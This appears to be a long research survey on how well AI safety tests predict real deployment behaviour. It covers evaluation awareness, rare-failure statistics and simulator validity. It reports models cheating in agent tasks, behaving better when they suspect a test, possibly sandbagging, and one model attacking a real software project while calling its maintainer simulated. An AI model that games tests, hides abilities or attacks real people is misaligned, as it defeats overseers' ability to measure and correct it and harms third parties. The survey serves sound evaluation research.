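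A single "aware" category is too coarse because a model may behave differently depending on whether it guesses a test's purpose correctly. Suppose a model guesses correctly in 40% of test runs and succeeds in 60% of those, guesses wrongly in another 40% and succeeds in 20% of those, and treats the task as real in the remaining 20% and succeeds in half of those. Its test score is 42%. A newer model behaves identically under each belief but guesses correctly in 70% of runs and wrongly in 10%, so it scores 54%. If both models treat nearly all real tasks as real, both succeed about 50% of the time in use. The test therefore underrates the old model, overrates the new one, and shows an improvement that does not occur in use.

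It is less clear how much of the gap in Hsu and Arnesen's study comes from beliefs. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so the warnings in the test may have been more ambiguous, or the agent may have had a stronger reason to ignore them. Either difference would lower the test score even if the agent had no awareness of being in a simulation. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose had the largest gaps, which supports the explanation based on beliefs, but six models are too few to rule out coincidence.

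*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability to follow instructions than when its reasoning treated them as tests of its boundaries.

### Experiments with a single sentence

The simplest way to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) added a sentence saying that the question was part of an evaluation, and compared responses with and without it. The study collected 12,800 judgements from 20 models on 32 scenarios about whether to start a war. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian victims became the most important factor for 12 with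 it. Giving opinions about invented wars is very different from acting as an agent at work, but the design isolates the effect of the sentence.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to an agent task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. For its successor, Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%. An evaluator who had measured the effect only on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that awareness hardly matters, and would have been wrong about Fable 5.2. The result is tentative, since it comes from one environment and a couple of days' work. The line also hints at the purpose of the test, so it may have had more effect than a bare statement that the agent is being tested.

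In other experiments, researchers manipulated awareness of being tested inside the model instead of in the prompt. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

A model can also behave worse when it believes its work is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that reward cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to help by saying its answer would be graded and making the grader visible. If a model like this could easily tell it was being tested, the test would overstate the danger in ordinary use.

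### When a model mistakes reality for a simulation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the real internet. The model attacked a real, unrelated software project while describing the project's maintainer as a simulated person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this mistaken belief caused the attack.

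They took the summary of its work that the model had written just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it couldn't harm anyone. In separate runs, they stopped to ask it about the maintainer.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of its task, but when it continued working, it attacked just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in all 25 runs. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where they said, if asked, that an attack would cause real harm, although for some this depended on how the researchers worded the question.

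Asking a model whether a situation is real may not reveal the belief it acts on, or even whether that belief matters. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. It often treated weak clues, such as the project's use of AI coding tools, as proof that the maintainer was simulated, even though many real programmers use these tools. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on with its task.

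The researchers also tested eight models in 100 similar invented scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. The researchers say they can't confidently credit the newer Anthropic models' lower rates to better alignment, because those models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs.

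A model that treats the test as unreal may attack more readily, which would make the test overestimate real harm, but a model that treats it as a check on its conduct may hold back, which would make the test underestimate harm. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. The model attempted the final stage in 32% of runs, but it is not known how often it would do so on the real internet.

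Järviniemi and colleagues advise against disregarding misbehaviour whenever a model says that its surroundings are simulated, because models also say this when it is false. They cite OpenAI's finding that such statements appear in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, and the July incident shows that the misbehaviour can affect real people. However, the replays were themselves simulations, and the evidence about what the models believed comes largely from what they wrote.

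### Awareness that leaves no trace

Stated awareness is the easiest of the three measures to collect, but it can miss many cases. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, and warns that monitoring outputs will systematically miss models that act on awareness without stating it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a Mythos model that behaved as if it were in a test without mentioning this in its chain of thought.

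Hidden awareness also makes corrections to a test result less accurate. If the earlier example model, which is aware in 70% of tests and 10% of real use, says so only half the time, the evaluator sees stated awareness in 35% of test runs and treats the other 65% as unaware. But the model is also aware in more than half of those silent runs, so their misbehaviour rate is about 3.8% instead of the 6% for unaware runs. With these figures, the awareness formula gives a predicted deployment rate of about 3.8%, which is better than the raw 3.2% but still far below the true 5.6%.

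Researchers look for unstated awareness by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The internal distinction between tests and deployment followed a regular curve as model size increased. A probe can show that a model's activity contains this information, but not that the model uses it to decide what to do.

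Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic adds that this would also weaken confidence that models can't exploit gaps in monitoring. It is particularly concerned about sandbagging, in which a model could hide a dangerous ability in order to improve its chances of release or avoid closer supervision.

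### Making tests harder to recognise

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* groups remedies into three kinds: making tests more like deployment, keeping information about tests out of training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested.

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to start from real material. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI's replays and its tool simulator for coding agents also start from real material.

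Adding background detail may not keep a model from recognising a test if the task is hard to believe. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. An agent might accept a sparsely described office but not an email that reveals an executive's affair just as the executive plans to shut the agent down. In that study, removing instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models. But if the product's real instructions include such a request, removing it makes the test less like deployment.

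For developers, the level of stated awareness on deployment prompts is a better benchmark than zero, since the awareness formula depends on the difference between testing and deployment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this level with the level in its safety tests. The two were similar for the Beam model except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to the report, a model may be aware without stating it, so matching levels of stated awareness could still hide a large difference in actual awareness.

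Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by finding the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes tests from real use and subtracting it while the model runs. This can show how the model might behave without that awareness. But the altered model isn't the one the developer will release, and the change may affect more than awareness. As a control, researchers can subtract an unrelated pattern of the same size and see whether behaviour changes as much. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* adds that researchers usually treat awareness as a single quantity to suppress, although different beliefs about the test can have opposite effects.

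Keeping descriptions of tests out of training data might stop a model from recognising famous benchmarks, but a capable model could still notice when a tool gives contradictory outputs. O3's stated awareness of being tested also rose during training on tasks unrelated to alignment tests.

### An experiment that could settle it

Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use but matched the cases only roughly. The experiments with added sentences changed systems' beliefs about whether they were in a simulation but did not include real use for comparison. A better experiment would change those beliefs and compare tests with real use, using the same cases for both.

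The customer-service company could take low-risk requests from real customers and run each one live and as a replay. In both settings, it would randomly add one of three notes to the agent's instructions: one saying that the conversation is a test, one saying that it is real, and a neutral one of similar length. The neutral note is needed because any extra text might change the agent's behaviour. If the test note changes behaviour equally in both settings, and the replay still differs from live use when the agent's awareness of being tested is the same, the remaining gap is ordinary mismatch between the two settings.

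A note won't convince the agent every time. Suppose the test note raises the share of conversations in which the agent is aware of the test from 10% to 70%, and lowers misbehaviour from 5.6% to 3.2%. Dividing the 2.4-point drop in misbehaviour by the 0.6 increase in awareness gives an estimate that awareness lowers the misbehaviour rate by 4 percentage points, the same as the difference between 6% and 2% in the earlier example. This estimate is valid only if the note affects behaviour through awareness alone and the company can measure awareness accurately. Comparing notes that name different purposes for the test would show whether the agent's guess about the purpose matters more than awareness itself.

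To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the company would need about 1,100 conversations with each note. If misbehaviour were 100 times rarer, it would need roughly 120,000. The company would also need to repeat the experiment for new models, as the two versions of Fable suggest, and it couldn't include cases where a mistake would hurt the customer. For those cases, developers would have to assume that awareness has the same effect as in the low-risk ones, though a model may be most likely to suspect a test when the stakes look high.

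## Whether simulators can estimate how often rare failures occur

Some failures, such as a self-driving car killing a pedestrian or a chatbot helping someone make a weapon, matter even if they happen only once in a million uses. Even a perfect simulator may not produce one in a practical number of runs.

### What a test without failures shows

If a system fails with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a tester sees no failures, setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A million runs without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about three failures per million runs. A system that fails twice per million runs would still have a 14% chance of completing a million runs without a failure.

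Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. It has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A developer would need to simulate 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Measuring its rate takes far more, because after K failures the standard error is roughly 1/√K of the estimated rate. To be 95% confident that the estimate is within 20% of the true rate, the developer needs about 96 failures, or nearly a billion conversations.

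Repeating the same test cases helps less than it seems to. Suppose a developer replays 10,000 conversations 100 times each, for a total of a million runs. If the failure needs a kind of conversation that occurs once in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 is of that kind, however many times they are replayed.

If a system fails once in a million replies, a grader that wrongly flags only one reply in 10,000 will produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

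### The detection threshold in OpenAI's audit

Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that it would contain no new kind of misaligned behaviour. No audit can rule out misbehaviour at every rate, so they also registered a rule for calculating the lowest rate their audit could rule out. They applied the rule to about 700,000 items of ChatGPT traffic from one to three weeks after release.

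The rule assumes that the audit finds every new type of misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times in the sample, and that there are at most 10 new types. The researchers accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, which allows 0.5% for each type. The threshold is therefore a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, because a type with that rate appears 20 times on average in 700,000 items and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times.

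The audit found nothing new, but apart from the earlier test with calculator hacking, there is little evidence that it would catch every type of misbehaviour that appears 10 times. If it needed 50 examples to notice a new type, the threshold would rise to about 0.01%. Misbehaviour just below even the original threshold could occur more than 28,000 times a day in a product that writes a billion replies a day.

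A developer could do the same calculation for a replay before release, but would also have to assume that the replay produces each misbehaviour at its real rate.

### Running the risky cases more often

A tester who knows where failures are likely can learn more from the same number of runs. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the cases into groups, decides how many runs to give each group, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of cases in deployment.

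Suppose 1% of cases are risky and fail once in 1,000 runs, while the rest fail once in a million. The overall failure rate is about 11 per million runs. The table shows three ways to use a million runs.

| | Risky cases | Other cases | Expected failures (risky + other) | Standard error, as a share of the true rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same mix as deployment | 10,000 | 990,000 | 10 + 1 | 30% |
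| Half and half | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500 + 0.5 | 13% |
| Most efficient split | 242,000 | 758,000 | 242 + 0.8 | 12% |

With the equal split, about 90% of the remaining variance comes from the group the tester thought was safe. This group has a 61% chance of producing no failures. The tester could then say only that the group's failure rate is probably below six per million, so the overall rate could be as high as 16 per million. The most efficient split therefore gives most of the runs to the safer cases.

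Importance sampling extends the idea from groups to individual cases. The tester draws cases from a distribution q in which failures are more common than in the deployment distribution p. Each failure then counts as p(x)/q(x), where x is the case that produced it. With the equal split, risky cases are 50 times as common in the test as in deployment, so each of their failures counts as 1/50. Each failure among the other cases counts as 1.98, as much as 99 failures among the risky cases. If the tester overlooks a kind of failure and makes it very unlikely in the test, the estimate will usually be too low and look precise. Occasionally a failure of that kind will turn up and make the estimate jump.

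Both methods work on a black box when the tester changes only the cases, but the tester needs to know how common each case is in deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of Deployment Simulation could use stratified sampling to replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble. They warn that this won't reveal failures that depend on a new model's new abilities if the old conversations never call for those abilities.

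### Self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem before developers of chatbots did. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Even if the cars caused no deaths, they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

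Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the 3/n rule, this showed only that their death rate was probably below 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was probably no higher than the human rate.

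In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated accident probabilities with adaptive importance sampling, which uses early simulated runs to find where failures are likely and then concentrates later runs on those cases. They started from a model of standard traffic and tested a complete driving system in a highway scenario. Their method was 2 to 20 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic at random.

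The weights in such a test come from the traffic model, so the model has to be right about unusual as well as typical behaviour. If sharp lane changes are twice as common on real roads as in the model, the estimated rate of crashes they cause will be half what it should be, however many runs the evaluator does.

The control variates that Luo and colleagues used in 2025 are better suited to measures that every drive produces, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, than to crash rates, because a small number of real drives would probably contain no crashes. Near misses are easier to measure, but a developer who wants a crash rate must still estimate how often a near miss becomes a crash.

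### Searching for inputs that trigger a rare output

A language model's failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model chooses its words partly at random and seldom picks the harmful ones. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the first case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three very small models that always pick the highest-scoring next token (a word or part of a word), and fed them random strings of tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. They tried to estimate how often a model would pick a particular token.

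To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on about four billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. They compared four methods:

- Independent token gradients. The method uses the model's gradients to find which input tokens raise the target's score, then makes those tokens more common. This is importance sampling with each position in the input treated separately.
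- A random walk through inputs. The method changes one token at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the target's score. This is also importance sampling, but it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Recombined activations. The method records the model's internal activity just before it scores the possible outputs, and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records give more than four billion artificial ones. The calculation treats the two parts as independent.
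- A bell curve. The method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and calculates how often the gap would close.

Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the method that recombined activations, and the bell-curve method was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. Of the two kinds of importance sampling, the gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

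Importance sampling depends on finding some inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a hypothetical model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces one chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on a model's internal activity could eventually handle cases where searching fails.

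The ranking of the methods also depends on how researchers score them. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score is:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so the estimates were adjusted before scoring with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that evaluators wouldn't have those probabilities in practice.

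Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to give overestimates. They also tried a new version of splitting, a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one case in ten reaches the first level of danger, and one in ten of those reaches the next, six such steps give a probability of one in a million. Their version takes these steps through the model's internal activity.

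When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was the best method on two of the models and roughly tied with recombining activations on the other. When underestimates counted much more, recombining activations did better than splitting because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might therefore prefer recombining activations, even though it is less accurate.

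These experiments are far from a realistic test of a chatbot. The tokens in a real conversation depend on one another, and a developer worried about a single token could block it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none had occurred. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.1% will usually get a safe reply in a test, but measuring the probability still reveals the risk.

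The forecast uses the ten riskiest queries. If a query has elicitation probability P, its score is ψ = −ln(−ln P). At the risky end, the method assumes a straight-line relationship:

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has about a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has about a 10⁻³ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If the relationship continues, the exponent will shrink by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to −2.25 at 10,000 and about −1.7 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour.

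Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with queries written by another model. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

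They also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment would contain a particular harmful text. This chance can be high even when no single query is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one in 50,000 chance of producing the text, the chance of seeing it at least once is 86%. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

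Most of these experiments used the probability that the model assigns to a specific text, which requires access to its output probabilities. The researchers also tried a black-box version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled 100 or 500 replies to each query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The average error for the riskiest query was a factor of about 1.5. But this version needs some queries that fail often enough for failures to appear in the sample. If no query fails more than once in 100,000 replies, 500 replies to each will probably contain no failures.

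The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ. Attackers change their queries when they learn what works, so a failure that is rare today could become common after someone shares a successful prompt. Even without attackers, the ten riskiest queries in a small test may provide no information about a failure with a different cause, such as a rare phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave.

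### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it may give a harmful reply to a given query only rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each.

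To avoid sampling so many replies, they make an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They sample replies from this copy and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

Suppose the original gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it half the time. Each such reply has a weight of 1/5,000. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, and 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

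If the copy is too different from the original, it may rarely produce the failing replies that the original is most likely to give. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the copy with the original, or let the copy write only the beginning of the reply. They choose the mixture that should give the most stable estimates. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

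The comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful replies. It therefore supports estimates of around one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 much better than the method's smallest estimates, which were below one in 100 billion. A language model classified which replies were harmful, and its mistakes would affect both sides of the comparison.

An estimate for one query may not apply even to a slightly different wording. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings, it was 19%. If users were equally likely to ask the original question or any of its 25 rewordings, the riskiest wording alone would bring the average rate to at least 0.7%.

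To predict the risk from new queries, Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded queries to forecast the highest risks among the other 70%. The forecasts were accurate, but the split was random, so both parts almost certainly contained rewordings of the same original requests. Real users would also make new requests.

### What access the methods need

Outside evaluators often have only black-box access, which rules out most of these methods.

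| Method | What it needs | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | Gradients, output scores and the probability of each input | Best of their four methods, but often gives zero for the rarest outputs |
| Wu and Hilton, recombined activations | Internal activity | Tends to overestimate |
| Jones and colleagues, specific texts | Output probabilities | Off by a factor of about 50 on average for the riskiest query |
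| Jones and colleagues, repeated sampling | Black-box access | Off by a factor of about 1.5, on failures common enough to count |
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, checked down to about one in 10,000 |

The errors aren't directly comparable because the studies estimated different things. The studies all checked their estimates against larger numbers of runs of the same models, on inputs that the researchers had chosen or generated, and none compared its estimates with failures in real use.

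### Where simulators are least tested

Engineers mostly check simulators in ordinary conditions, which are safe to reproduce and supply most of the real data. Rare failures tend to happen in extreme conditions, where engineers have checked the simulator little or not at all. Importance sampling concentrates the test on those conditions. It may also steer the test towards faults in the simulator, since unrealistic crashes count as failures too.

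In the stratified example, suppose risky cases really fail once in 300 runs instead of once in 1,000. The true overall rate is then about 34 per million, but the simulator gives 11 per million with a standard error of 13%.

Testers of a language model can get its replies from the real system, so the doubt is mainly about whether the simulated situation is realistic. Testers may not know what a desperate or malicious user would write, or what a tool would return after an agent has damaged the server it runs on.

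The most useful evidence would come from real trials in the risky conditions, with the danger removed. Engineers can drive a car at a soft dummy on a test track, or give an agent fake credentials on a real but isolated server. This takes far fewer trials than testing under ordinary conditions. If the system fails once in every 1,000 risky trials, engineers can expect 10 failures in 10,000 risky trials, but they would need about 910,000 trials across the normal mix of cases to expect as many.

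Engineers can also check a simulator against recorded accidents and near misses, by starting it from the conditions just before each event and seeing whether it reproduces the outcome. They need both kinds of record, because a simulator that turns every near miss into an accident could still reproduce every accident correctly.

Engineers can also check a simulator's estimate for each step that leads to a failure. Suppose the simulator estimates that another car cuts in sharply once in 10,000 miles, that the self-driving car brakes late in one of 100 such cases, and that one in 100 cases of late braking ends in a collision. Together, these estimates imply one collision per 100 million miles. A million miles of real driving would include about 100 sharp cut-ins but only one case of late braking. That would test the estimated rate of cut-ins well and the rate of late braking poorly, and it would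 not test how often late braking ends in a collision. Engineers could then use a test track to study what happens after the car brakes late.

After release, a widely used chatbot can quickly provide direct evidence of how often rare failures occur. With a billion replies a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would happen about 100 times a day. If the developer can detect those failures, it can check the forecast against them, though by then they will have reached users.

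## Whether accuracy shown in one setting carries over to new models and users

Evaluators can measure a simulator's accuracy only with systems and users they already have data on, but they usually need to decide about new ones. The customer-service company, for example, can compare simulated and real customers using its current agent, but it has to decide whether to release next month's agent, which will also serve customers in a second country. Statistical guarantees like those of Lin and colleagues don't solve this problem, because they cover only the population the evaluator has already sampled.

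### When reweighting is enough

Suppose first that the company keeps its current agent and only the country changes. At home, the agent misbehaves in 0.1% of routine cases and 2% of conflicts. In the new country, 25% of cases are conflicts, compared with 10% at home. Reweighting gives a forecast of:

75% × 0.1% + 25% × 2% = 0.575%

This forecast is correct if two conditions hold:

- The agent behaves the same way within each kind of situation in both countries. If customers in the new country press their demands harder, and the agent misbehaves in 3% of conflicts there, the real rate will be 0.825%.
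- The company has data on every kind of situation that occurs in the new country. Suppose 4% of cases there involve payment by instalments, which the company doesn't offer at home. Even if the forecast is right for the other 96%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.55% to 4.55%.

These conditions trade off against each other. If the company divides conflicts more finely, for example by language or amount of money, the agent's behaviour is more likely to be the same within each category, but the company is more likely to have no data for some categories.

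### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, worked out when researchers can transfer a causal effect from an experiment in one population to another they can only observe. They call this transportability. Their method starts with a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means the first affects the second.

The company's diagram has three parts: the agent, the situation and misbehaviour. Arrows run from the first two to misbehaviour. For each part that might work differently in the new country, the evaluator adds a square with an arrow pointing to that part. The squares stand for unobserved factors that could cause such differences (Bareinboim and Pearl, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, 2013). Leaving out a square is a strong claim that the part works the same way in both countries.

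If the only square points to the situation, the countries differ only in how common each situation is, and the company can reweight. If a square also points to misbehaviour, reweighting is not enough. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), Pearl calls a result transportable only if the available data give the same answer in every model that fits the diagram. Here, the agent could misbehave in 2% or 3% of the new country's conflicts, and either rate would fit what the company knows. The company needs real trials in the new country to find out which is right.

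A new agent can also change the mix of situations. For example, a curt agent might turn routine requests into conflicts, which adds an arrow from the agent to the situation in the causal diagram. If customers in the two countries react differently to curtness, the company needs to know the mix that the new agent produces in the new country. It can't observe that mix before the agent is in use there, but a limited release would show it fairly quickly, because estimating the mix takes fewer conversations than measuring rare misbehaviour.

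Reweighting can make a correct estimate wrong. Suppose the company identifies conflicts by searching for the word "complaint", and people in the new country use that word more freely, although real conflicts are equally common in both countries. The home rate would have been right for the new country, but reweighting by the word raises it.

With a diagram, evaluators can work out before collecting any data whether a transfer is possible and what they would need to measure. However, they have to use their own knowledge to decide where to put the squares, and if they leave one out by mistake, the method will give them a wrong formula.

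### When a simulator's error grows with the quality of the policy

Evaluators can use the same diagram with the simulator and deployment as the two populations. The diagram will then nearly always have a square pointing to misbehaviour, because simulators are imperfect. Developers often measure the simulator's error on older systems and assume it will be the same for a new one.

Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *PrimeSim* with eight policies whose success rates in LIBERO, a physics simulator, ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. They ran each policy from the same 300 starting positions in LIBERO and in two video simulators, also called world models. One was their own system, PrimeSim, and the other was a publicly released reference model.

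The reference model underestimated the three best policies by much more than the others. The table shows its results for those three.

| Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the reference model | Gap | Share of successes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 79.0% | 67.0% | 12.0 points | 15% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% | 12.7 points | 15% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% | 18.3 points | 22% |

The average gap for the other five policies was just under 5 points. A developer who had checked the reference model only on those five would have badly misjudged the best policy and ranked it below the other two in the table.

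Part of the pattern could come from a constant proportional error. If the model turned 15% of every policy's successes into failures, it would understate a 30% success rate by 4.5 points and an 80% rate by 12. The developer could correct for this by dividing each simulated rate by 0.85. That works well for the first two policies in the table, but it puts the best one at 78.5%, still 6.5 points too low. Chance may explain some of the remaining error, since each policy had only 300 runs.

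Another possible reason is that better policies depend on parts of the simulator that weaker ones rarely use. If a robot misses a cup, the simulator only has to show an arm moving through the air, but if the robot picks the cup up, the simulator also has to get the grip right. Results from Davies and colleagues, who tested PrimeSim on unfamiliar scenes of robots folding clothes, are consistent with this. PrimeSim followed the arms accurately but showed the cloth less accurately as the contact became more complex.

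Error doesn't have to grow as policies improve, though. PrimeSim ranked all eight policies correctly, and its estimates were all within 7.0 points of LIBERO's results, with an average gap of 2.8 points. Davies and colleagues also trained a policy inside PrimeSim, which was a harder test because the policy could have learned to exploit PrimeSim's mistakes. The policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%, so its error didn't increase. However, the training was short, and longer training would give a policy more opportunity to find such mistakes.

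All these comparisons used LIBERO, itself a simulator, as the standard, and all eight policies were versions of one robot model. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet shown that PrimeSim can replace tests on physical robots.

### Changes in use over time

The mix of situations can change even when the model doesn't. Williams and colleagues compared the week-to-week variation in ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates within a release with the changes between releases. The variation within a release was larger for the median category, but the changes between releases were larger for the categories that changed most.

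If changes in what people ask cause much of the weekly variation, developers should replay the most recent conversations available. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period in their main study to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects. They later concluded that recent conversations might have been better.

But the weekly variation has other possible causes. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompt and made other adjustments during these releases, so the model may have behaved differently in the same situations. That would violate the first condition, and choosing different conversations wouldn't fix it. Some of the variation is probably chance. The sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A misbehaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about three times in a typical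 week, but could easily appear once or six times.

A developer who replays only last week's conversations gets a more up-to-date mix but may have too few to measure rare misbehaviours. One compromise is to use a longer period and give recent weeks more weight.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came less from older conversations than from the replay environment. This is good evidence about releases a few months apart, with similar models and users, but WildChat is a tougher test.

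### Replaying public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the misbehaviour rates in the replays with the real rates in ChatGPT.

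Forecasts from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So outside evaluators could use WildChat to tell common misbehaviours from rare ones, but they would often be wrong about which of two models is safer in a given category.

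In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations also triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predated that behaviour by more than a year.

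Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's chain of thought, which the grader needs to identify many kinds of deception. Without it, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for these categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact. Outsiders may also lack the software OpenAI used to generate the replies, and that software included ChatGPT's full set of safeguards, so someone using the public programming interface might get different rates from the same conversations.

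### Other companies and agents

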